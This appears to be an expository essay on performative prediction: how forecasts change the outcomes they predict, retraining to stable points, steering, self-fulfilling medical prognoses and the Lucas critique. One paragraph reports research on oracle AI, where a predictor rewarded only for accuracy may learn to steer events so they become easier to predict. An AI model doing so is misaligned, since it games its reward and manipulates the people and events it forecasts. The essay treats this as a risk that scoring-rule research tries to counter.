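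Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If nobody reacted to the forecasts, the event would happen in 60% of cases in one category and 40% in the other. Under the stable model, the rates are about 64% and 36%, and the forecasts match them. The optimal model, which has the lowest possible error, forecasts 75% and 25%, but the actual rates are 67.5% and 32.5%. It exaggerates the difference between the categories, and people's reactions make part of the exaggeration come true.

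### When retraining settles down

A natural response to shifting data is to keep retraining. Perdomo and colleagues study the simplest version, in which each new model is the one that best fits the data the previous one produced. If the agency first publishes 0, 30% of the banks fail, so next time it publishes 0.3. Then 45% fail, so it publishes 0.45, and after that 0.525. The forecasts approach 0.6, and each round halves the remaining distance.

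The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which this always happens. It assumes that the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth. Both conditions concern the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as the model's parameters change:

- Strong convexity means that the slope rises by at least γ for every unit that the model moves. The loss then curves upwards like a bowl, with a single clear lowest point.
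- Smoothness means that the slope changes by at most β for every unit that the model moves or a data point changes. A small change in the data can't then cause a large change in which way the model should move.

If ε < γ/β, retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance.

For the squared loss (y − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − y). It changes by 2 for every unit that θ or y moves, so γ and β both equal 2. The condition is then ε < 1, which means the outcome must move less than the forecast does. In the banking example, εβ/γ is 0.5, so the distance halves each time.

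The proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. Write G(θ) for the model that best fits the data θ produces, and compare it with G(φ) for some other model φ:

1. G(φ) is the best fit to φ's data, so on those data the average loss has zero slope at G(φ).
2. Now replace φ's data with θ's data. The two distributions differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so smoothness allows the slope at G(φ) to change by at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
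3. On θ's data the lowest point is G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope at G(φ) must be at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and G(θ).

Steps 2 and 3 together give γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining is a *contraction*. By Banach's fixed point theorem, repeated retraining then converges to a single fixed point, which is the stable model.

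Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions doesn't hold. Suppose drivers respond to congestion forecasts by avoiding the road so strongly that a forecast of θ makes the true probability 1 − θ. Then ε = 1, which is just too large. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct, but an agency that starts at 0 will alternate between 1 and 0 and never reach 0.5. Strong convexity matters even when people hardly react. If the loss is linear in θ, the best model is always at one end of the allowed range. In one of the paper's examples, a tiny shift in the data sends each retrained model to the opposite end from the last.

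The theorem also bears on whether retraining can expose an empty concept, which can survive only if people react strongly enough to produce the whole difference it predicts. In the example with two categories, the category makes no real difference if μ = 0. If ε = 0.3 and the first model wrongly forecasts a gap between the categories, people's reactions will produce 30% of that gap. The next model will forecast the smaller gap, people will produce 30% of that, and after a few rounds the gap will almost disappear. World A is different because the lenders' reaction is all or nothing. A forecast of 30% produces a failure rate of 30%, so retraining on those data leaves the empty pattern in place.

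It is hard to know whether real reactions are weak enough for the theorem to apply. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring, starting from real data on borrowers, but they chose how the borrowers would react. They assumed that people would change features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, and that these changes would not affect who defaulted. The simulation can illustrate how retraining behaves for different values of ε, but not what ε is for real borrowers.

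### Learning and steering

At the stable forecast of 0.6, exactly 60% of the banks fail, so the agency's forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A less honest forecast would still get a better score. When the published forecast is θ and the true probability is q, the average squared error is

(θ − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is one half. If the agency publishes 0.6, the first term is zero and the second is 0.24. If it publishes 1, 80% of the banks fail, so the error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The error is lower even though the forecast is further from the true probability, because publishing it made the outcome easier to predict.

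| Published forecast | True failure rate | Error on the data it produces | Error on the data that 0.6 produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The third column is the performative risk, which falls steadily as the forecast rises, so the optimal forecast is 1. Ranking the forecasts by this score reverses the order depositors would choose, since the forecast with the best score also has the most failures.

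Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. If model φ produced the current data and someone is thinking of switching to θ, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's loss on the current data, and reducing it is *learning* in the ordinary sense. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data, and reducing that is *steering*. For a switch from 0.6 to 1, the first part is 0.40, much worse than the current loss of 0.24, but steering takes off 0.20, which leaves a total of 0.20.

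Even a small amount of steering improves the agency's score. If the agency publishes 0.62 instead of 0.6, 61% of the banks fail. The 0.01 gap between forecast and truth is squared, so it adds only 0.0001 to the error. The event also becomes slightly more predictable, which reduces the error by 0.0021. The same reasoning applies to any calibrated forecast, unless the true probability is exactly one half or doesn't respond to the forecast.

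A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, rewards people for reporting what they really believe when their forecasts have no influence on the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point once forecasts do have influence. A fixed point is a forecast that matches the probability of the outcome after the forecast is made. In the paper's deliberately simple simulations, forecasts that maximised the score were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

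Oesterheld and colleagues are concerned with *oracle AI*, a proposed AI system that only makes predictions and doesn't pursue goals of its own. Some researchers hope that such a system would be safer, but if its training rewards accuracy alone, it may learn to influence events to make them easier to predict. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that brings the highest-scoring forecast as close as they like to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it, provided that the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They prove that this is impossible for three or more outcomes. A fixed point may still be a bad one. In their bank run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points.

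How far a forecaster should exaggerate to get the best score depends on how strongly people react. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) covers this for yes-or-no events whose probability changes linearly with the forecast. If the failure rate were 0.36 + 0.4θ, the calibrated forecast would still be 0.6. The best score would come from publishing 0.8, after which 68% of the banks would fail and the error would be 0.232. When the event's probability moves by at least half as much as the forecast, as in the main example, the best forecast in their model is always at one end of the scale.

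Steering doesn't always do harm. If the failure rate were 0.1 + 0.5θ, the calibrated forecast would be 0.2, with an error of 0.16. Publishing 0 would cut both the failure rate and the error to 0.1, so the agency would improve its score by preventing bank failures. When reactions are self-fulfilling, steering makes common events more common and rare events rarer, whether or not anyone wants them. Perdomo notes that a designer who cares about the outcome can add it to the loss, for instance by penalising failures as well as errors.

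At the stable point, the agency can't tell from the data that a better model exists. The last column of the table shows how each forecast would score on the data that result from publishing 0.6. On those data, 0.6 scores best and 1 scores much worse, even though 1 would score better than 0.6 if the agency published it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

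More data of the same kind wouldn't help. In another country, 60% of the banks might fail whatever the agency publishes. At a forecast of 0.6, its data would look exactly like those in the main example, but publishing 1 there would give an error of 0.40. The concept behind the forecast would also be adoption-independent there, while in the main example half of the failures at 0.6 happen only because depositors react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) draws the general conclusion that anyone can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would do on the data that other model would itself produce.

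The earlier rounds of retraining contain some of the missing information. When the agency raised its forecast from 0 to 0.3, the failure rate rose from 30% to 45%, which gives the slope of 0.5. If the response was a straight line and nothing else had changed in the meantime, the agency could work out the whole response from those records, but not from its latest data alone.

### Slow reactions, outside changes and missing outcomes

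In the original framework, D(θ) depends only on the model in use now, so publishing the same forecast twice must produce the same distribution of outcomes, whatever the agency published before. The framework also scores each model after people have fully reacted to it. But depositors may take months to respond, and banks that failed last year stay closed even if the agency's new forecast is more optimistic.

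Later work adds memory by letting the next distribution depend on the current distribution Dₜ as well as the model h in use, which *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) writes as T(Dₜ, h). Suppose that each year's failure rate is halfway between last year's rate and the rate that the new forecast would eventually produce. If the agency has been publishing 0.6 and switches to 1, the failure rate rises from 60% to 70%, then 75%, then 77.5%, and gradually approaches 80%. The error rises from 0.24 to 0.30 in the first year and doesn't fall below 0.24 until the third. It takes until the fifth year for the total error since the switch to fall below what it would have been with a forecast of 0.6.

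Slow reactions therefore make steering harder to detect. An investigator who compared the failure rates before the switch and one year after it would find a rise of 10 percentage points, half of the full effect. Tsoy and colleagues also study forecasts that change faster than people can react, such as estimates of road congestion. If such a forecast is scored before anyone has responded, a forecaster who cares only about that score should tell the truth. But a forecaster who will also make later forecasts may gain by distorting the first, because it changes the conditions they will have to predict.

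*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the entire history of models. On music platforms, for example, past recommendations shape what people later want to hear. There may then be no single stable model, so the paper considers stable sequences of models. A sequence is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. Like the original definition, this one has the weakness of ignoring how the fixed model would have changed the data.

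The world can also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds such outside changes, so the stable and optimal models may move over time. In the banking example, suppose a recession raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points at every forecast, to 0.4 + 0.5θ. The stable forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.8, twice the recession's direct effect, because depositors react to the gloomier forecasts. Outside changes also make it harder to learn how outcomes respond to forecasts from old records, since a rise in failures after a new forecast may be due to the recession.

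Retraining assumes that the modeler sees the outcome of every case, which is often untrue. A lender who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can mislead the process and undermine the guarantee that it will reach a stable model. The paper also finds that records of previously accepted applicants can narrow the uncertainty, assuming a limit on how much outcomes depend on the model.

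In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study samples that react to predictions differently from the wider population. An app's existing users, for instance, have seen its predictions, while potential users have not. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true and the wider population makes them false. The model would then do very well when tested on existing users but fail with new ones. The researchers also identify a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The stronger the effects of predictions, the harder it is to draw reliable conclusions from the data. However, they find that retraining on the distorted samples can improve the guarantees for new cases.

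The original framework also assumes that people react to the same model that the institution uses. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) drops this assumption and allows an institution to disclose one model and use another. In the banking example, the agency could publish 1, wait for depositors to react, and privately forecast 0.8. Its private error would be 0.16, lower than that of any honest public forecast. An auditor who checked only the private forecasts would find them perfectly calibrated, although half of all banks failed only because the agency had published 1 instead of 0.

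## Why accuracy after adoption can be misleading

An observation favours a concept only if it is more likely when the concept is right than when it is wrong. Once people adopt a concept, their adoption can make the predicted outcome likely in either case. When that happens, the concept's continued success is little or no evidence that it is right, though people naturally treat it as evidence.

Kopec expresses the rule about evidence as a likelihood ratio. If H is the hypothesis and O is the observation, the ratio is

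Pr(O | H) / Pr(O | not H)

where Pr(O | H) is the probability of O if H is true. A ratio above 1 makes O evidence for H, a ratio below 1 makes it evidence against H, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes it no evidence at all. If someone has announced the prediction, both probabilities must take people's reactions into account.

In the example of the 1,000 banks, suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the pattern is empty (world A) and that it reflects a real weakness (world B). One flagged bank then fails. If lenders ignored the pattern, this failure had a 5% chance in world A and a 30% chance in world B, so the analyst should now favour world B by 6 to 1. A second failure would raise the odds to 36 to 1. But if lenders cut off all the flagged banks, each failure had a 30% chance in both worlds, so the odds stay even however many flagged banks fail.

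The rule about evidence is hard to reject. Both Bayesians and likelihoodists accept it, though likelihoodists prefer to compare H with one specific rival because "not H" groups together theories that make different predictions. Kopec expects a similar problem in the frequentist methods that most social scientists use, but does not develop the argument.

Whether the premise about adoption is true depends on how people react. It certainly holds for a strongly self-fulfilling prediction, which must come true once somebody announces it, whether the theory is right or wrong. When reactions are weaker, how much evidence the outcome provides about the theory depends on who reacts and how.

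### An election with three voters

Kopec works this out for an election in which A, B and C each vote for candidate X or Y. The hypothesis is that A will vote for X. An analyst who believes this hypothesis predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, each voter tosses a fair coin and votes for X on heads.

If A votes for X, X loses only when B and C both toss tails, so X has a 3/4 chance of winning. If A votes for Y, X wins only when B and C both toss heads, which has a 1/4 chance. X is three times as likely to win when A votes for X, so a win for X is fairly good evidence that A voted for X.

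Now suppose the analyst announces the prediction over a loudspeaker. Kopec considers three possible reactions:

- **B is persuaded.** B votes for X outright, while A and C still toss their coins. X is certain to win if A votes for X, and otherwise needs heads from C.
- **B and C compensate.** A tosses first and tells the others the result. If A is voting for X, they toss as before. If A is voting for Y, they both vote for X.
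- **B and C follow.** A again tosses first and tells the others. If A is voting for X, they do the same. If A is voting for Y, they toss as before.

| | X's chance if A votes for X | X's chance if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio | X's chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 1/2 |
| B is persuaded | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3/4 |
| B and C compensate | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
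| B and C follow | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 5/8 |

All three reactions make X more likely to win, so the prediction is weakly self-fulfilling each time. But X's win is weaker evidence for the hypothesis when B is persuaded, and stronger evidence when B and C follow. When B and C compensate, X's win is evidence against the hypothesis, but an analyst who didn't know about the compensation would count it as evidence for the hypothesis.

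Knowing how much the announcement helped X isn't enough to find the right ratio. Suppose B votes for X whenever A votes for Y, and everyone otherwise tosses a coin. X's overall chance is 5/8, the same as when B and C follow, but the ratio is 1.5 instead of 4.

The announcement also makes a defeat for X stronger evidence about how A voted. If B is sure to vote for X and X still loses, A must have voted for Y. Without the announcement, a defeat would have favoured that conclusion by only 3 to 1.

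Kopec calls these examples highly unrealistic, but lenders and regulators could produce similar effects. Suppose lenders inspect every flagged bank and cut off only those with a real weakness. A flagged bank might then have a 60% chance of failing if the pattern is real and a 5% chance if it is empty. The ratio rises from 6 to 12 because the lenders' inspections add information. Now suppose lenders cut off every flagged bank, but regulators rescue the weak ones. The chance of failure might then be 10% if the pattern is real and 30% if it is empty, so each failure would be evidence against the pattern.

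### Forecasts that pass every test in a set

Kopec's ratios apply to predictions that something will happen. For probabilistic forecasts, such as "X has a 90% chance of winning", Kopec suggests that scoring rules would have to be involved, and expects similar problems. Perdomo studies probabilistic forecasts and evaluates them by two standards stricter than ordinary calibration.

*Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. If the collection includes small banks and banks with many foreign loans, then 30% of the small banks with a 30% forecast must fail, and so must 30% of the banks with foreign loans and the same forecast. Perdomo writes the requirement as

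|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in the collection

The features of a case are x, the forecast is p and the outcome is y, so the error is y − p. The test c picks out the cases to check. For example, it could equal 1 for small banks with a 30% forecast and 0 for all other cases. E is the average over the cases that arise once people have reacted to the forecasts, and ε is a small tolerance. If the only test equals 1 for every case, the forecasts only have to be right on average, which is the standard used by Simon (1954) and by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954).

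*Outcome indistinguishability* is a standard for forecasts. A judge sees the features of a case, the forecast and an outcome, and uses a fixed rule to answer yes or no. The outcome is either what really happened or a random draw based on the forecast, so a 30% forecast of failure produces a failure 30% of the time. Forecasts meet the standard if every judge in a chosen collection says yes equally often to the real and simulated outcomes. Perdomo shows that this is equivalent to multicalibration for events that either happen or don't.

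A forecaster can meet these standards however people react, as long as their reactions change the outcomes but not the features. The K29 algorithm, one method Perdomo uses, makes forecasts one at a time. For each forecast it might publish next, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. It then looks for a forecast where this sum is zero, which means that the weighted past errors don't lean too high or too low. If the sum is positive at 1, meaning that outcomes have exceeded forecasts, it publishes 1, and if the sum is negative at 0, it publishes 0.

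This process produces n forecasting rules, one from each round. For each new case, the final forecaster picks one at random. The guaranteed limit on its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the limit. Perdomo notes that this rate is no worse than the rate for forecasts that don't influence events.

The algorithm can pass the tests just by keeping its errors balanced, without modeling why banks fail or how lenders respond. It could do this equally well in world A and world B, so passing the tests can't show that the pattern behind the forecasts is real.

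The forecasts needn't even be informative. Perdomo proves this with an event that has no features to learn from and whose probability g(p) closely follows the published forecast p:

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5

g(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

As in the earlier example of a government that prevents crises, no single forecast is right. But a forecaster can toss a coin to choose between two forecasts, 0.5 and 0.5001. The event has a probability of 0.51 after the lower forecast and 0.4901 after the higher one, so the errors cancel out. A test can detect them only if it distinguishes between these two nearly identical forecasts. The forecaster can pass any test that varies continuously with the forecast by choosing two values close enough together.

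These forecasts are always about 50%, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is about 0.25. If the forecaster published 0% every time, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Perdomo proves that forecasts that pass the tests are performatively stable, but these are about as far from optimal as possible.

The forecaster achieves the error of 0.01 purely by steering the event, so that score isn't a sign of knowledge either. Someone who saw only the scores would think this forecaster knew almost everything about the event and the other knew nothing.

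### A model that gains accuracy by harming patients

Accuracy can also improve because people acted on a forecast and made things worse, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical case, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest, because the side effects seem more justifiable for them.

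Researchers then build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model predicts worse survival for those patients and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In this example slow-growing ones don't respond at all, so the centre now treats only patients who don't benefit.

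Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, with these illustrative survival figures:

| | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Centre treats only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were in patients with fast-growing ones. When the centre treats everyone, both shares are 60 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. After the change, 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) had slow-growing tumours, and 80 of the 120 deaths (about 67%) were in patients with fast-growing ones. The model's AUC rises to 0.71 because 20 more patients with fast-growing tumours died.

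A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. But the staff might conclude that these patients were sicker than previously thought. If they retrained the model on the new records, it would predict 20% and become perfectly calibrated.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Within their simple framework, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment harms neither group, and doctors reserve it for patients with a good forecast, the AUC will stay the same or rise, however accurate the model was to begin with. In their simulations, harmful cases arose without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

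### When a falling AUC is good news

The opposite can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk, so only 15 of them have one. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it, even though it helped prevent 15 heart attacks.

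To tell whether a change in AUC is good or bad, one has to know whom the doctors treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the possibilities:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
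| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, only one group's treatment changes. The radiotherapy case belongs in the top row, where patients with a poor outlook lose their treatment. If the gap between the groups widens, those patients must be doing worse. The heart attack case belongs in the bottom row, where high-risk patients gain a treatment and a narrower gap means they are doing better.

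The table holds only if there are two kinds of patient and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. The mix of patients and everything else that affects outcomes, such as the quality of nursing, must also stay the same. Because these assumptions are restrictive, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals introduced without a proper trial.

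They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Calibration before use means that each group's forecast equals its outcome rate under the old treatment policy, and calibration afterwards means that the same forecast equals its rate under the new policy. The two rates must therefore be equal, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change had no effect. With more than two kinds of patient, calibration is a weaker check, because gains and losses can cancel out among patients who receive the same forecast.

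Van Amsterdam and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. If the centre withheld radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would stay the same and the model would stay calibrated, but those patients would avoid the side effects. The pattern in world B also stays calibrated after adoption but may still save the lenders money. In world A, a 30% forecast matches the failure rate only after adoption, so records from before adoption, had there been any, could have revealed the mismatch.

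Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency calls for monitoring models after they enter use, but mainly for how well they predict. The researchers would shift the focus to changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

In the radiotherapy case, a hospital could notice that survival had fallen. But when doctors have always acted on a prognosis, there may be no earlier survival rate to compare against. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, imagines two coma patients, Avery and Blake. Tests predict a poor outcome for both, so doctors withdraw life support and both die. Avery would have died anyway, but Blake would have recovered without severe disability.

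Mertens calls Avery's prognosis an *operative* self-fulfilling prophecy, because acting on it changed how the outcome came about but not the outcome itself, and Blake's a *transformative* one, because acting on it changed the outcome. The medical records contain two correct predictions and no sign that one was a mistake. If 100 patients had died in this way, the recorded accuracy would be 100% whether none or half of them were like Blake.

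Mistaken optimism is easier to detect because doctors continue treatment and can see if the patient dies. Doctors who learn from such records will therefore notice when their forecasts were too hopeful, but not when they were too gloomy.

A forecast that was once right can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital using the model refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Later improvements to the technology might give some of these patients a much better chance, but the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive ECMO.

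### Whether reflexivity is an ordinary statistical bias

In *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, Cejka (2022) accepts Kopec's point that reflexive predictions can change the weight of evidence, but denies that they pose a special problem for social science. Cejka argues that reflexivity is a type of statistical bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove from the predictions scientists use to test theories.

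This reply works when analysts know how people reacted. In the three-voter election, someone who knows that B and C compensate can use the correct ratio of 3/4 and treat X's win as mild evidence against the hypothesis. Kopec also thinks scientists could build such knowledge into better models. But sometimes the correct ratio is 1, as it is for the banking data. An analyst who uses that ratio will no longer be misled, but will still have no evidence about whether the pattern is real.

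Regression, the standard econometric method for separating several influences, runs into this difficulty. Flagged banks fail 25 percentage points more often than other banks. If every flagged bank lost its credit and no other bank did, regression can't estimate how much of this gap comes from a weakness that the pattern detects and how much from the loss of credit, because any division of the 25 points fits the data equally well. In world A the loss of credit accounts for all 25 points, and in world B the weakness does.

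Econometricians call an effect *identifiable* if the data and stated assumptions are enough to determine it. The effect of losing credit would be identifiable if some flagged banks had kept their credit for unrelated reasons. Suppose the lenders to 40 of the 100 flagged banks had never heard of the pattern. About 2 of those 40 banks would fail in world A and about 12 in world B, so the analyst could tell the two worlds apart.

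It matters why those banks kept their credit. If their lenders knew about the flags but had inspected the banks and found them sound, few of these banks would fail even in world B, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the pattern was empty. An econometric correction therefore needs either reliable knowledge of how people's reactions affect the outcome or comparable cases unaffected by those reactions. Records from before adoption can supply such cases if nothing else has changed. Otherwise, somebody may have to deliberately withhold the concept from some decision-makers.

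*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes a partial remedy for AI systems that learn from the results of earlier decisions to stop treatment. Developers could give less weight to outcomes that those decisions influenced. With large datasets, they might also identify patients whose doctors had no AI forecast or continued treatment despite a poor one. But doctors who ignore a poor forecast may have seen signs of recovery that aren't in the records, so their patients may not be comparable with the rest.

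Michelson argues, against Cejka, that statistical techniques alone cannot correct for such effects and that researchers also need a theory of how their instrument affects people. The banking example partly supports this, since no one can tell from the failure figures alone why some lenders kept lending. But if someone had chosen at random which lenders saw the flags, the analyst could compare the two groups without a detailed theory of how lenders think.

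Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, argues that a relationship's fragility matters for scientific method, rather than its reflexivity. A fragile relationship holds only intermittently or briefly. This argument suits someone who only wants to forecast failures in world A, whose main concern is how long the pattern will last. But a regulator who wants to prevent failures has to know that the lenders are causing them, even if the relationship never breaks down.

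## The Lucas critique: relationships that break when policy relies on them

In world A of the banking example, an empty pattern keeps predicting failures because lenders act on it. Economists have paid more attention to the opposite case, where a relationship holds for years and then breaks once a government relies on it. Their standard explanation is the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that relationships estimated from past data partly reflect what people expected policymakers to do at the time. If policymakers change their behavior, people revise their expectations and the relationships shift.

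### The Phillips curve

Prices and wages tend to rise faster in booms, when unemployment is low, than in slumps. Economists call this pattern the *Phillips curve*, after A. W. Phillips, whose 1958 study covered wages and unemployment in the United Kingdom from 1861 to 1957. Large forecasting models later included such a curve, and economists used them to simulate different policies. The simulations implied that a country could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued instead that a permanent change in inflation would not change average unemployment.

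A small invented model shows how the simulations could go wrong even with accurate data:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

The output gap is the percentage by which an economy's output exceeds its normal level. In this model, inflation raises output only if it surprises people. A baker who sees the price of bread rise faster than expected may think demand for bread has gone up, and bake more, when in fact all prices are rising.

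Suppose the central bank has aimed for 2% inflation for many years, so people expect 2%. By chance, inflation is 1% in some years and 3% in others, and the output gap is then −0.5% or 0.5%. An economist who plots these records without thinking about expectations will find a perfect straight line:

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

At 5% inflation, the line gives an output gap of 1.5%. The central bank finds this attractive and starts aiming for 5%. Suppose that each year people move their expectations halfway towards the actual rate:

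| Year of the new policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Gap according to the line | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 5% | 4.25% | 1.5% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 5% | 4.63% | 1.5% | 0.19% |
| Much later | 5% | 5% | 1.5% | 0 |

The gains add up to 3% of one year's output, and their long-run average is zero. If the bank had announced the new target and people had believed it, expectations would have moved to 5% at once and output wouldn't have risen. If the bank then goes back to 2%, people still expect 5%, so the output gap is −1.5% in the first year. By the time expectations have come down, the economy has lost the 3% it gained.

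The bank could keep the gap at 1.5% only by surprising people by 3 percentage points every year. If they expect last year's rate to continue, inflation would have to be 5%, then 8%, then 11%.

The line fails at 5% inflation, but it would also fail at rates within the range of past data. Inflation of 3% was common under the old policy and went with a gap of 0.5%, but it came as a surprise. A permanent rate of 3% would bring no lasting gain because people would expect it.

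As a concept, the line sorts years by inflation and predicts which will be booms. It would have passed any test on held-out years from the old policy. Its predictions were right until the central bank acted on them, so it is neither adoption-independent nor adoption-dependent. It even predicts the first year of the new policy perfectly, so an early check would support it. Lucas saw something similar in the inflation of the 1970s. Estimated Phillips curves had roughly forecast its first phase, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

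### Accurate forecasts and bad policy advice

Lucas wrote the standard economic model of the time as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where yₜ describes the economy in period t, xₜ contains policy and other outside influences, and εₜ stands for random shocks. The numbers in θ come from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists put a new path for x into the equation and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises how people decide to spend, invest and set prices, and that these decisions depend on what they expect. It is better to write θ(λ), where λ describes the policymaker's rule. In the small model, λ is the inflation target and the constant in the fitted line is −0.5λ, which is −1 for a target of 2% and −2.5 for a target of 5%.

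The slope of the line can change as well. Lucas derived it from firms that see the price of their own product but not the general price level. Suppose surprises in the general price level have variance σ², and movements in one product's price relative to others have variance τ². A firm whose price rises unexpectedly should attribute a fraction

w = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of the surprise to its own market, and expand output only for that part. If the two variances are equal, w is 1/2. For firms that produce 1% more when their relative price rises by 1%, this gives the slope of 0.5 in the small model. If a more erratic policy triples σ², w falls to 1/4 and the slope halves, because firms have good reason to pay less attention to surprises.

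Economists had looked for a permanent trade-off between inflation and output by estimating how output depends on current and past inflation and adding up the coefficients. Lucas showed that this method can give the appearance of a trade-off that doesn't exist. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and people have learned that about 60% of any rise in inflation carries over to the next year. The coefficient on this year's inflation is then 0.5 and the coefficient on last year's is −0.3. Their sum of 0.2 seems to mean that each extra point of permanent inflation raises output permanently by 0.2%. But the −0.3 reflects how people forecast under the old policy. Once they understood a policy of permanently higher inflation, they would expect all of it and the gain would be zero.

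Models with this flaw can still forecast well a few months ahead. Lucas noted that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted the constants when recent errors all went in one direction. In the small model, a forecaster who did this would track output fairly well as the gains from 5% inflation shrank. But once the adjusted line correctly showed no output gap at 5% inflation, it would imply that raising inflation to 8% would increase output by another 1.5%.

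Lucas concluded that using such models to compare policies is invalid, however well they fit past data or forecast the near future. Testing a model on held-out cases won't detect the problem if all of those cases were collected under the old policy.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

A central bank that moves from 2% to 5% inflation will eventually see that the promised gains have disappeared. A bank that has always run 5% inflation may never discover a similar mistake. People there expect 5%, and small accidental deviations still move output by half their size, so the bank's records fit this line exactly:

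output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 2.5

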